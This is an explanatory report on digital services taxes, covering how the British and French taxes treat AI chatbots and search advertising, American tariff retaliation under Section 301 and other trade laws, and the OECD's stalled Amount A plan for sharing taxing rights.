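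None of these laws mentions nationality, but their high revenue thresholds exempt most domestic firms. A British property website with £400 million of revenue, all of it from British users, pays nothing. An American competitor with £600 million of revenue worldwide, £50 million of it in Britain, pays £500,000, even though its British business is an eighth of the size. Governments say high thresholds spare small firms the paperwork, and they do have that effect.

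The number of firms paying the British tax rose from 28 to 32 in 2025–26, and the share from outside the United States increased, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). Chinese-owned services are not exempt. TikTok fits the definition of social media and AliExpress fits the definition of a marketplace, so their owners should be liable if they pass the thresholds.

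Counting the firms that pay is misleading, however, because a few of them pay nearly all of the tax. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) found that eighteen groups paid the British tax in its first year, and that five of them paid about 90% of it. Three or four more European payers would hardly change who bears the cost.

Which firms owe the tax also depends on which services it covers. The French tax excludes the supply of digital content, according to LegiFiscal. The British tax also leaves out streaming subscriptions. These exclusions help Sweden's Spotify as well as America's Netflix. A firm that owed the French tax challenged it as a breach of the constitutional principle of equality, but LegiFiscal reports that the law survived.

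The American complaint is partly right, since the taxes fall mainly on American firms and French politicians have hardly hidden that they intend this. The amendment to double the rate calls it the "GAFAM" tax, after Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. But American firms also dominate search, social media and online shopping, so even a tax without thresholds would raise most of its revenue from them. A lower threshold would address part of the complaint at little cost to the treasury, though it would be unpopular with many domestic firms.

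### Whether the taxes cover AI

The British and French laws predate ChatGPT, and neither lists AI as a taxable service. Whether an AI firm owes tax under them depends on how it makes its money.

**A chatbot subscription** is probably outside both taxes. A chatbot mainly connects a person with a model, not with other users, so it isn't a social network or a marketplace. It is less clear whether it counts in Britain as an internet search engine, which the law doesn't define. HMRC's *DST16200* describes one as a service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet, and *DST16400* adds that a search engine will, in principle, search the whole internet.

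ChatGPT can search the web, but people also use it to write code, draft letters and practise Spanish, so it is hard to call search its core purpose. Perplexity, which sells itself as a way to get answers from the web, is more likely to count as a search engine, though it would also have to pass the £500 million threshold to be taxed. HMRC could change its view as more people use chatbots instead of search engines. If it did, it could legally tax only a reasonable share of a subscription that also paid for other things.

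France's tax doesn't cover chatbot subscriptions, because the subscriber isn't using the chatbot to deal with other users or paying for advertising. If the $1 billion of AI services in the example were all subscriptions, a tax on the French model would raise nothing instead of $30 million.

**Access sold to developers** is also outside both taxes in most cases. When a bank pays Anthropic to use its models in the bank's own software, Anthropic is selling its own service, as a cloud company does. Britain has one possible exception. Under HMRC's *DST16600*, if a website offers web search using another company's technology, HMRC would normally treat the technology company as the provider of the search engine. This rule might cover an AI laboratory that ran web search for other companies' sites, but probably not one that only supplied a model to summarise the results.

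The two countries treat **advertising inside a chatbot** differently. France taxes targeted advertising on any digital interface, which presumably includes a chatbot. If an AI laboratory earned €1 billion a year from such advertising, €50 million of it in France, it would owe €1.5 million. The tax would not apply to advertisements chosen without using data about the user.

Britain's tax on digital revenue covers advertising only if it is linked to a search engine, social network or marketplace. The same advertisement in a chatbot would usually not be taxed. Google might find it harder than OpenAI to argue that its chatbot advertising falls outside the tax if that advertising benefited significantly from Google's search business, for example by using the same advertisers and data.

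**AI inside a search engine** is the clearest case in which these taxes apply to AI. If Google puts an AI-written answer above its list of links, the service is still a search engine, so Britain taxes the revenue from advertisements beside the answer. HMRC's description of a search engine already allows for results that are "other information" instead of links. France taxes revenue from the same advertisements if Google uses user data to target them.

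| Source of revenue | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscription | Probably not taxed, unless the chatbot counts as a search engine | Probably not taxed |
| Access sold to developers | Usually not taxed | Not taxed |
| Advertising inside a chatbot | Usually not taxed, unless linked to a listed service | Taxed if targeted with user data |
| Advertising beside AI answers in a search engine | Taxed | Taxed if targeted with user data |

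The taxes therefore treat competitors differently. If a person in Leeds asked Google and ChatGPT the same question, only Google would owe a digital services tax on what it earned from the answer. The tax could lose part of its base as users move from search engines to paid chatbots, although receipts have kept growing so far.

The government wouldn't necessarily lose money overall. Suppose Google earns £50 a year from advertisements shown to this person, which brings in £1 of DST. If the person switches to a chatbot that costs £240 a year including VAT, the government loses the £1 but collects £40 in VAT, mostly at the subscriber's expense.

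## How trade retaliation deters digital taxes

A country can adopt a digital services tax (DST) without anyone else's agreement, but the United States may respond with tariffs. Some governments have given in to American threats. Canada abandoned its DST the day before the first payment was due, and several Asian governments have promised not to adopt one. But Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria have collected theirs for years, and the United States has apparently never collected a tariff it imposed over a DST.

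### Section 301 investigations

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government penalise foreign practices that it finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, runs the process. Its case against Brazil, as USTR (2026) describes it, went through five steps:

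1. On 15 July 2025, USTR opened an investigation and asked Brazil for talks, which took place nine months later.
2. It invited public comments and held a hearing in September 2025.
3. On 1 June 2026, it ruled that certain Brazilian practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce, and it proposed a tariff.
4. It invited more comments and heard 77 witnesses in early July.
5. On 15 July 2026, the legal deadline, it announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods.

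Section 301 sets no maximum tariff, and the same office, the US Trade Representative (USTR), investigates, rules and chooses the penalty. The procedure therefore delays a tariff more than it prevents one, and it can take less than a year. According to USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*, the office began a case about goods made with forced labour on 12 March 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Trump Administration Imposes New Section 301 Tariffs on 60 Trading Partners* (2026) reports that tariffs took effect on 24 July, just over four months later, on goods from 60 economies, including the EU and China.

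Section 301 allows the US to retaliate with fees and restrictions on foreign services as well as tariffs. In late 2025, USTR threatened to retaliate against European companies over the EU's treatment of American technology firms, a dispute covered in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The companies USTR named included Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral.

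### The Supreme Court ruling and Section 122

During 2025, President Trump relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which let him act much faster. The law lets a president who has declared an emergency regulate imports, and Trump claimed that this included imposing tariffs. He used it to raise the tariff on most Chinese goods from 34% to 84% one day and to 125% the next. He did not have to wait for an investigation or hold a hearing at which the targeted government could object.

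In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the justices noted that Congress delegates its tariff powers clearly and with careful constraints. The government had to refund importers who had paid the tariffs, according to PBS's *Trump imposes double digit tariffs on dozens of countries*.

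Trump replaced them within hours by imposing a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, with some exceptions. He used Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows temporary tariffs to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems. The tariff began on 24 February, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026). Section 122 limits such tariffs to 15% and 150 days, as Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026) explains. The forced-labour tariffs started just as the 150 days ran out, because officials wanted to avoid a gap.

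The ruling made threats slower to carry out, but they remained credible. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told reporters in March that "the tools may change" but the policy would not, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties*. He also suggested that later investigations could target digital taxes.

| Power | Highest tariff | Duration | What the government must do first |
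|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | No tariffs allowed since February 2026 | – | – |
| Section 122 | 15% | 150 days, unless Congress extends it | Find a serious balance-of-payments problem |
| Section 301 | No limit | Four years, renewable | Investigate, ask for talks and invite comments |
| Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 | 50% | No fixed limit | Find that a country discriminates against American commerce |

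### The proposed tax on foreign investors

Congress has also considered retaliating through the tax system. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have added Section 899 to the US tax code. If a country had a DST or another tax that the United States considered unfair, people and companies from that country would have paid more US tax on dividends and some other income. The extra tax would have started at 5 percentage points and grown by 5 each year, until the rate was 20 points above the normal one. An Austrian company that owed 15% on its American dividends would have owed 20% in the first year and 25% in the second.

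Unlike a tariff, which harms a country's exporters, Section 899 would have harmed its investors. It would therefore have threatened rich countries that own many American shares, even if they sell few goods to the United States. It might also have hurt American companies by making foreigners less willing to invest in them.

Congress dropped the proposed Section 899 in June 2025, after the G7 governments reached an understanding on how the global minimum tax would treat American companies. The understanding didn't require any country to repeal its digital services tax. Congress could revive the proposal, but American companies that want foreign capital would probably raise the same objections.

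### What a small country would risk

In the earlier example, a country buys $1 billion of AI services a year from an American firm. A 3% DST covering all the services would raise $30 million. Suppose the country also sells $5 billion of goods a year to the United States, which responds to the DST with a 25% tariff on all of them. If trade did not change, the tariff would raise $1.25 billion, about 42 times as much as the DST.

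The country wouldn't lose the whole $1.25 billion, because American importers pay the tariff. Its exporters lose only if they cut their prices or sell less. Suppose they keep their prices and American buyers order 30% less, so exports fall by $1.5 billion. If the workers and factories that made those goods can earn 80% as much from other customers, the country loses the remaining 20%, or $300 million a year, which is still ten times the revenue from the DST.

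The government might adopt the DST anyway if it thought a tariff was unlikely. The DST would bring a certain gain of $30 million, and a tariff would cost $300 million, so the government breaks even on average when the chance of a tariff is 10%. The table compares this case with a smaller tariff and a larger one. The figures for the 100% tariff are based on an assumed 80% fall in American orders.

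| American response | Tariff charge if trade did not change | Country's annual loss | Chance of a tariff at which the DST breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on $120 million of selected goods | $30 million | $7 million | The country gains even if the tariff is certain |
| 25% on all $5 billion of goods | $1.25 billion | $300 million | 10% |
| 100% on all $5 billion of goods | $5 billion | $800 million | Just under 4% |

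These figures favor the DST because they count all $30 million as a gain. If local customers pay half of the tax through higher prices, the country takes only $15 million from the foreign firm, and the break-even chance of a 25% tariff falls to 5%.

The size of a retaliatory tariff matters far more than whether there is one. A tariff meant to raise about as much as the digital services tax would hardly deter a government that wanted the revenue, but the threat of a tariff on all the country's exports would deter it even if the threat were probably a bluff.

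### France and the truce of 2021

The United States first responded to a digital services tax on 10 July 2019, when the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of France's tax, a day before the French parliament gave it final approval. In December, the office reported that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French goods such as champagne and cheese. France postponed collection of the tax in January 2020, and the United States held off on imposing the tariffs.

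In July 2020, the US Trade Representative set a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, but delayed it until the following January. The tariff would have come to about $325 million a year, roughly what the French tax was raising. France resumed collecting its tax in December 2020. The United States then suspended the tariff before collecting any duties.

USTR had meanwhile investigated ten more jurisdictions. In June 2021 it announced action against six of them (Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey), according to documents listed in its *Section 301*. It planned 25% tariffs on a total of about $2 billion of their goods but immediately suspended them to allow time for negotiations.

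The United States reached a compromise with Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain on 21 October 2021, and later made agreements with India and Turkey, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Investigation Digital Services Taxes*. The five European countries could keep their digital services taxes until Amount A, the OECD plan to share taxing rights, came into force. They would then credit firms for some of the tax paid in the meantime. In return, the United States withdrew its tariffs. Amount A never came into force, and the truce expired in mid-2024.

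The five countries benefited from this. France lost less than a year of collection, and all five raised several years of revenue without incurring a tariff. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, complains that the United States suspended its retaliation to hold talks that have yet to produce results. That account is fair, though the talks were also a way to avoid a trade war with allies.

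The threat may have worked better on governments that were still deciding whether to adopt a digital tax. USTR also investigated plans for such taxes in Brazil, the Czech Republic, Indonesia and the EU, but closed the cases in March 2021 because none of the four had adopted one. None of them has a DST today, whereas six of the seven countries that had already adopted one still do. The American threat can't explain all of the difference, because EU members also disagreed about the tax. But a government that already collects a tax would lose revenue by repealing it, and has seen that the US didn't impose the tariffs.

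### Canada and India

Canada is the clearest case of successful deterrence. Its 3% digital services tax became law in June 2024. The first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered revenue going back to 2022 and would have cost American firms about $2 billion. On 27 June, Trump ended trade talks because of the tax and threatened new tariffs. Canada cancelled the payment two days later, and the talks resumed. Parliament repealed the tax in March 2026.

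The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, more than $400 billion worth in 2024. A 1% tariff on all of them would have raised over $4 billion a year, twice the entire first DST payment. Trump could still use the emergency law in June 2025, so he could have imposed a tariff within days.

Canada gave up its digital tax without gaining secure access to the American market. On 1 August 2025, the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods that did not qualify under the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. Trump ended the talks again in October because of a television advertisement. By early August 2026, a few months after the repeal, the United States had also imposed new tariffs on Canada under Section 338, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Canada may still have avoided something worse by giving up the tax.

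India had two taxes on digital firms, which it called equalisation levies. From 2016, one took 6% of payments for online advertising, and from 2020, the other took 2% of foreign firms' online sales. India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024, soon after its truce with the United States expired. It abolished the 6% levy on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. India evidently hoped for better treatment in trade talks, but by the end of August 2025 many of its goods faced American tariffs of 50%, including 25 percentage points as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

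Both countries gave up reliable revenue in exchange for uncertain tariff relief. That uncertainty should make other governments more reluctant to concede, because a threat works best when a country believes that giving in will end it. But a government that faces losing hundreds of millions of dollars in exports may well concede for even a modest chance of relief.

### Promises in trade deals

The United States also used its tariffs to get promises from countries that had no digital services tax. Malaysia and Cambodia agreed in October 2025 not to impose one that discriminates against American companies "in law or in fact". Indonesia made a similar promise in February 2026. According to ITIF, South Korea made a broader promise that its policies on digital services would not discriminate against American companies.

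The words "in fact" matter because DSTs fall mostly on American firms, even though they don't mention nationality. Most of the largest AI suppliers that sell abroad are American, so a Malaysian tax on large AI firms could easily break the promise. VAT should be safer, since local suppliers pay it too.

Such a promise costs a government little now because it gives up a tax it wasn't collecting. It could cost much more later if the country's businesses spend much of their income on American AI. The bargain also looks worse since the Supreme Court ruled that the US government had no right to charge the emergency tariffs that many trading partners were trying to reduce. The promise still has some value to the United States, because a government that broke it could face a Section 301 case.

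### Britain and the threat of a 100% tariff

Britain also had much to lose from retaliation. The United States bought about $68 billion of British goods in 2024, so an extra 10% tariff on all of them would come to about $6.8 billion, more than five times what Britain's digital services tax raised in 2025. Britain still kept the tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, and again after an American threat in April 2026.

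Britain probably chose differently from Canada for several reasons. It sends only about a sixth of its goods exports to the United States, and it had been collecting the tax for five years when Canada was about to start. By April 2026, the US Supreme Court had also taken away the president's fastest means of retaliation. But Britain had resisted throughout 2025, when Trump could still use it, so the ruling can't be the whole explanation.

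A White House memorandum in February 2025 authorised USTR to renew its investigations of the British, French, Austrian, Italian, Spanish and Turkish digital services taxes (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*). In April 2026, Greer said that USTR had drafted possible Section 301 actions on digital trade barriers in several countries (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). But USTR's list of cases in May still showed no new investigation of a digital services tax.

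On 26 June 2026, Trump went much further, threatening a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, as Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports. He said the tariff would take effect immediately and override trade deals. The EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States a day earlier and did not back down, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

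It was unclear which countries Trump meant. He spoke of European governments close to adopting a tax, and of what would happen "if they proceed", which suggests new taxes rather than existing ones. That could include many governments, since roughly half of the OECD's European members have proposed, announced or adopted a digital services tax, according to Tax Foundation figures in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

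The United States does not appear to have imposed any such tariff by early December 2026. The large tariff actions after the threat had other stated grounds. The July tariffs on 60 economies concerned forced labour, and in November USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that Trump announced an investigation of the EU on 24 July over fines, including one of €890 million that the EU had just imposed on Google.

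Trump would also have trouble finding a law that allows an immediate 100% tariff. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15% and Section 338 caps them at 50%. Section 301 has no cap but requires an investigation. Section 232, a national security law that applies to particular products, also requires one. USTR could perhaps move faster against Britain or France by reusing its earlier findings, since it promised further monitoring when it ended those cases. A country adopting its first DST would probably have at least a few months to negotiate or change its mind.

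### Brazil's 25% tariff

The United States' 25% tariff on Brazil was only partly a response to Brazil's digital policy. Digital trade and electronic payments made up one of the six grounds for it. The others were Brazil's low tariffs for Mexico and India, weak enforcement against corruption, poor protection of intellectual property, barriers to American ethanol and illegal deforestation. USTR did not say how much of the 25% was due to each.

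No digital tax appears among the findings published by USTR (2026) in June. The digital complaints were about two other matters:

- Brazilian courts secretly ordered American social media companies to remove political content and suspend users, and they fined or blocked companies that refused. The social network X was unavailable in Brazil from August to October 2024.
- Brazil's central bank both regulates and owns Pix, a popular instant payment system that competes with American payment companies. It requires financial institutions with more than 500,000 accounts to offer Pix, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026).

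USTR also looked at Brazilian restrictions on sending personal data abroad but made no finding about them. Although the Brazilian case is not an example of retaliation over a DST, it shows that the United States is willing to put a 25% tariff on a wide range of a country's goods partly because of how that country regulates American technology firms. This makes US threats over DSTs more believable.

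The tariff has not changed Brazil's policy. The Government of Brazil (2026) rejected the findings in July. On 25 November, the United States proposed a further 10% tariff on finished Brazilian aircraft and a higher one on sugar. Greer said these were meant "to help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Brazil replied the same day that it would not yield to pressure over Pix and its digital commerce rules, and that it reserved the right to retaliate, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026). Brazil can resist longer than Canada because it sends only about an eighth of its exports to the United States.

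### What makes the threat weaker

Economists who studied the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 found that US importers bore nearly all of the cost, because foreign exporters mostly did not lower their prices. In the bargaining example, the United States would charge its own importers up to $1.25 billion to spare one technology firm a $30 million tax. The US government keeps the tariff revenue, though, so the country as a whole loses much less than the importers do. The tariff may also be worthwhile for the United States if it discourages many other countries from adopting a DST.

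The exemptions in the Brazilian case suggest that the US government worries about these costs. USTR proposed to exempt goods that Americans can't produce enough of and goods whose loss could disrupt the whole economy. It also exempted finished aircraft at first. So a country that sells coffee or scarce minerals to the United States is probably safer from retaliation than one that sells clothes, which American shops can easily buy elsewhere.

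A country's vulnerability to US tariffs depends less on its size than on how much it sells to the United States. If the country in the example exported only $100 million of goods there, a 25% tariff would raise at most $25 million, less than the DST raises. Some poor countries with few American customers could therefore adopt a DST with little fear of tariffs, though the United States could still cut aid or refuse visas. Large economies have a different advantage because they can retaliate. The EU could restrict American technology firms in a market of about 450 million people, a threat Costa Rica can't match.

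Countries would also be safer if they acted together. When the United States puts a tariff on one country's shirts, American shops can buy from its neighbour, so the exporters lose many sales. If ten shirt-making countries adopt a DST together and face the same tariff, the shops have fewer alternatives and must pay more of the tariff themselves. The five European countries probably benefited from negotiating together in 2021. But acting together does not fully protect countries, since the United States was willing to put forced-labour tariffs on 60 economies at once.

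### Discrimination and the right to tax

The United States objects to the design of DSTs as well as their cost to American firms. USTR concluded in 2021 that the six taxes it had reviewed were unreasonable, discriminatory and burdensome. It argued that their high thresholds and choice of services single out American firms. It also objected that the taxes apply to revenue instead of profit and reach companies without a permanent establishment, contrary to normal international practice.

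Governments with a DST reply that taxation is a sovereign choice. No country needs American permission to tax sales to its own residents, and the usual practice USTR defends gives market countries very little. The US state of Maryland has made a similar choice by taxing large companies' revenue from digital advertising, and much of that tax also falls on Google and Facebook. A European Commission spokesperson told Accounting Today that the EU's rules apply equally and fairly to all companies.

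The sovereignty argument is valid, but it doesn't protect a country from retaliation, because the United States can equally call its tariffs a sovereign choice. A better objection is that the United States has promised other World Trade Organization (WTO) members to keep most of its tariffs below agreed limits. A 25% tariff above those limits probably breaks that promise unless the WTO has authorised it. Brazil has said it may bring a case at the WTO, but it would be unlikely to get a binding result soon. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to work since 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing.

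A government could weaken the legal case against its digital services tax by lowering the thresholds, but this would probably not weaken the political case, since American firms would still pay most of the tax.

### China

China does not appear to have retaliated over a digital tax. It has had less reason to do so than the United States, because only a few Chinese services, such as TikTok and AliExpress, are large enough abroad to owe much, and Chinese AI firms still earn little from foreign customers. But China has used trade pressure in other disputes. In 2020, it put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. If Chinese AI firms began to earn large profits abroad, a country that taxed them might have to worry about Chinese tariffs as well as American ones.

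## The OECD plan to share taxing rights over large firms

A country that taxes foreign technology firms on its own risks American tariffs, but an agreement that included the United States would remove most of that risk. Governments came closest to such an agreement on 8 October 2021, when the Inclusive Framework, a group of about 140 jurisdictions that negotiates tax rules at the OECD, agreed on a two-part plan. Pillar One would let market countries tax some of the profit of the largest multinationals, even those with no office or staff there. Pillar Two is a minimum tax on large multinationals. According to Regfollower (2021), a tax news service, 136 members joined, but Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not.

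Under Pillar One, market countries would receive a new taxing right, called Amount A, and give up their digital services taxes (DSTs) in return. They never received the new right, because the treaty that would have created it needed American approval and did not get it.

### How Amount A would have worked

The OECD (2021) statement of the agreement and the later treaty text, which the accounting firm BDO summarises in *OECD Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, describe a calculation in five steps:

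1. A multinational group falls under the rule if its worldwide revenue exceeds €20 billion and its profit exceeds 10% of that revenue. Oil, mining and other extractive businesses are exempt, as are regulated financial services.
2. Market countries may tax 25% of the group's profit above the 10% margin. Existing rules still apply to the rest.
3. The market countries divide that 25% in proportion to the group's sales in each. A country takes part only if the group earns at least €1 million there, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion.
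4. Each country taxes its portion at its own rate.
5. The countries where the group already pays tax on this profit either exempt it or give a credit for the new tax, so that the group doesn't pay twice.

A sale counts in the country where customers use the product, even if the seller sends the invoice to another country. If a bank bought AI licences through Dublin for its staff in Lisbon, the sale should in principle count in Portugal.

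Suppose the American firm in the $1 billion example sells $50 billion of AI services worldwide at the same 30% margin. Its profit is $15 billion, which exceeds 10% of its revenue by $10 billion. Market countries may tax a quarter of that excess, or $2.5 billion. The country in the example buys 2% of the firm's services, so it may tax $50 million of the profit. At a rate of 20%, it collects $10 million, or $1 per resident.

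A 3% DST on the same sales would raise $30 million. The gap depends on the firm's profit margin:

| Worldwide profit margin | Profit the country may tax | Revenue at 20% | Revenue from a 3% DST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Nothing | Nothing | $30 million |
| 20% | $25 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| 30% | $50 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $20 million | $30 million |
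| 70% | $150 million | $30 million | $30 million |

Amount A would therefore match the DST only if the firm were more profitable than Nvidia, whose operating margin was 67% in its latest quarter.

The two taxes also differ in who bears them. Amount A applies only to profit above a 10% margin, which is a crude measure of rent, so the firm would have little reason to raise its prices. Much of the cost would fall on the home country rather than on customers. The United States taxes qualifying export income at about 14%, so relief on $50 million of profit would cost it $7 million. The firm would pay $10 million to the market country and save $7 million at home, for a net cost of $3 million.

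If the firm booked its profit in a tax haven that charged no tax, it would have no tax to reclaim and would bear the full $10 million. The treaty placed the duty to give relief first on places where a group reported unusually high profit compared with its payroll and equipment. Ireland fits that description well, which helps explain why its finance minister expected the agreement to be expensive.

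### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the market country doesn't already tax any of the firm's profit. If it did, the treaty could have reduced its portion of Amount A. A sales office with $500,000 of profit would probably make no difference, but if the firm had a large research centre in the country and reported $200 million of profit there, the country might get little or nothing extra. Amount A would mostly benefit countries that have a firm's customers but not its operations.

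Amount A also applies only to firms with a profit margin above 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic have more than enough revenue to qualify, but neither has a 10% margin, so it would currently raise nothing from them. It might still raise nothing for some time after they became profitable, because the treaty required a newly covered group to have a margin above 10% in the current year, in at least two of the previous four, and on average over all five. A firm that first passed 10% in 2028 would owe nothing before 2030.

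Larger technology groups would owe tax sooner, because the formula uses the whole group's profit margin. If Google sold AI subscriptions at a loss, a market country could still tax part of Google's overall profit in proportion to Google's sales there, including those subscriptions. The agreement also covered very profitable divisions of less profitable groups. Amazon's cloud business, with its 35% margin, could have qualified on its own even if Amazon's shops had lowered the group's margin below 10%. Market countries could then have taxed profit equal to 6.25% of their local cloud sales.

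The comparison also overstates what a DST would raise, because the $30 million is calculated for a tax on every AI service. A DST on the French model wouldn't cover chatbot subscriptions, whereas Amount A doesn't depend on a list of taxable services.

### The revenue estimates

Amount A would have given market countries the right to tax about $200 billion of profit a year, according to the OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges of globalisation* (2023). Worldwide tax revenue would have risen by between $17 billion and $32 billion a year. International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD* reports an earlier estimate of $125 billion in reallocated profit. The OECD (2023) attributes the later changes in the estimate to higher profits at the largest firms and to better data and modelling.

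The extra revenue is only 8.5% to 16% of the reallocated profit, less than most countries' tax rates, because the countries that give relief from double taxation lose revenue. Even the lower revenue estimate is nearly five times the $3.5 billion that the five main European digital services taxes raised in 2025.

Only about half of the profit would have come from large digital companies, and the OECD counted electronics manufacturers among them. The United States had insisted that the rule cover all kinds of large, profitable firms so that it would not single out American technology companies. France could have taxed more of Google's profit, for example, and the United States more of the profit of the French luxury group LVMH.

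These estimates use data from 2021, before the AI boom. Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter was about $66 billion above a 10% margin. If profits continued at that rate, Nvidia alone would give market countries about $66 billion of profit to tax each year, a third of what the OECD estimated for all firms combined. But most of it would stay in the United States, where most AI chips end up. If 18% of Nvidia's sales were in smaller economies, in line with their estimated share of AI computing power, they could tax about $12 billion of its profit. A 20% tax on that would raise $2.4 billion a year, mostly for countries with large data centres.

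According to the OECD, rich, middle-income and poor countries would all have gained revenue on average, and low-income countries would have gained the most relative to the corporate tax they already collect. Most of the money would still have gone to richer countries because they buy more. The World Bank's low-income countries, a smaller group than the one in the IMF's estimates, produce only about 0.5% of world GDP. If they also made up 0.5% of these firms' sales, they could tax $1 billion of the $200 billion and, at a 20% rate, collect a total of $200 million a year. Their actual share of sales is probably smaller.

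### Objections from developing countries

Many developing countries thought they would give up too much for too little in return. Kenya had a 1.5% DST when it refused to join. In the $1 billion example, a tax at that rate on all the services would raise $15 million, 50% more than Amount A. Kenya's tax also applied to firms far too small for Amount A, and the agreement would have required Kenya to drop the tax for those firms too.

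Critics often complained that the plan covered too few firms. In its *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges*, the BEPS Monitoring Group, a network of tax specialists who often criticise the OECD, called an early version a "stop-gap" for only around a hundred multinationals. African tax officials had asked for at least 35% of the profit above the 10% margin, not 25%. That would have raised the country's revenue in the example from $10 million to $14 million, still less than half of what the DST would bring in.

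Brazil, Colombia and India recorded objections to specific parts of the treaty, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention*. One was to a rule that could reduce a country's share of Amount A if it already collected withholding taxes from the group. Some governments also disliked giving outside panels the power to settle tax disputes. The rules were also daunting for a small tax office, since the explanatory statement alone ran to 638 pages.

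The plan's supporters could point to its gains for poor countries and to the chance that it would cover more firms later. The revenue threshold could fall to €10 billion seven years after the treaty took effect, if Amount A was working well. One lead tax authority would also check most of a group's calculations on behalf of all the countries involved, which would spare small tax offices much of the work.

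I find the objections persuasive for countries that can run a DST safely, but less so for countries that depend on American customers.

In the earlier example, a retaliatory American tariff would cost the country $300 million a year. If the chance of that tariff exceeds about 7%, a safe $10 million is worth more than $30 million that could provoke it.

### Why the treaty never took effect

Amount A needed a new treaty to override the usual rule about permanent establishments. Governments planned to sign it in 2022 and apply it from 2023. The OECD did not publish the text until 11 October 2023, and countries still could not sign it then, as the accounting firm EY explains in *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023).

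Before the treaty could take effect, at least 30 states with a combined 600 of 1,000 points had to ratify it. Each country's points reflected how many of the affected multinationals had their headquarters there, according to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*. The United States had more than 400 points, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Insights* (2026). The other countries together therefore had fewer than 600, so the treaty could not take effect without American ratification.

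A lower threshold would not have helped much. Countries that have tax treaties with the United States would still have needed its consent to change them. Without US relief from double taxation, many of the largest firms would also have paid tax twice on the same profit, giving the US government a strong reason to retaliate.

Ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. In 2024, the Democrats and their allies had 51 seats, so they would have needed at least 16 Republican votes. Rebecca Burch, a Treasury official in the Trump administration, later said that Amount A "was never going to pass in the United States". She had a political interest in saying so, but the party split in the Senate is evidence for her claim.

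The Inclusive Framework missed its last deadline for opening the treaty for signature, the end of June 2024. One remaining dispute was over Amount B, a simpler way to set transfer prices for routine sales and distribution work. The United States wanted it to be compulsory, and India was among the countries that objected. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ended any realistic chance for the treaty by declaring that the OECD agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it.

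### The pause on new digital taxes

The one immediate effect of the October 2021 agreement was that its members promised not to impose any newly enacted digital services tax (DST) until the end of 2023, or until the treaty took effect if that came sooner. Countries that already had a DST could keep collecting it. Five European governments made their separate truce with the United States later that month.

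In July 2023, most members agreed to extend the pause on new digital services taxes for another year, but only if enough countries signed the treaty by the end of 2023. The treaty wasn't open for signature by then, so the pause lapsed. Canada had rejected the extension and passed its own digital services tax in June 2024.

The pause probably delayed some taxes. Alvarez & Marsal report that many countries held back while they waited for an agreement, and Canada's first payment would have come earlier without the pause. But fear of American tariffs also discouraged governments, and the two effects are hard to separate. Any delay mostly benefited the American firms that would have paid. Market countries gave up possible revenue for more than two years and received no new taxing right in return.

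The agreement's more lasting achievement was to get 136 governments, including the United States, to accept an old idea in 2021, that a country may tax part of a foreign firm's profit because the firm's customers live there. They also accepted a formula for dividing that profit, which the BEPS Monitoring Group called historic despite its other criticisms. This gives market countries a useful argument, especially in the United Nations negotiations that began later, but no legal right. Treaties that protect a firm from tax on its profits where it has no permanent establishment are still in force, and the US government no longer accepts the principle.

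### The talks in 2026

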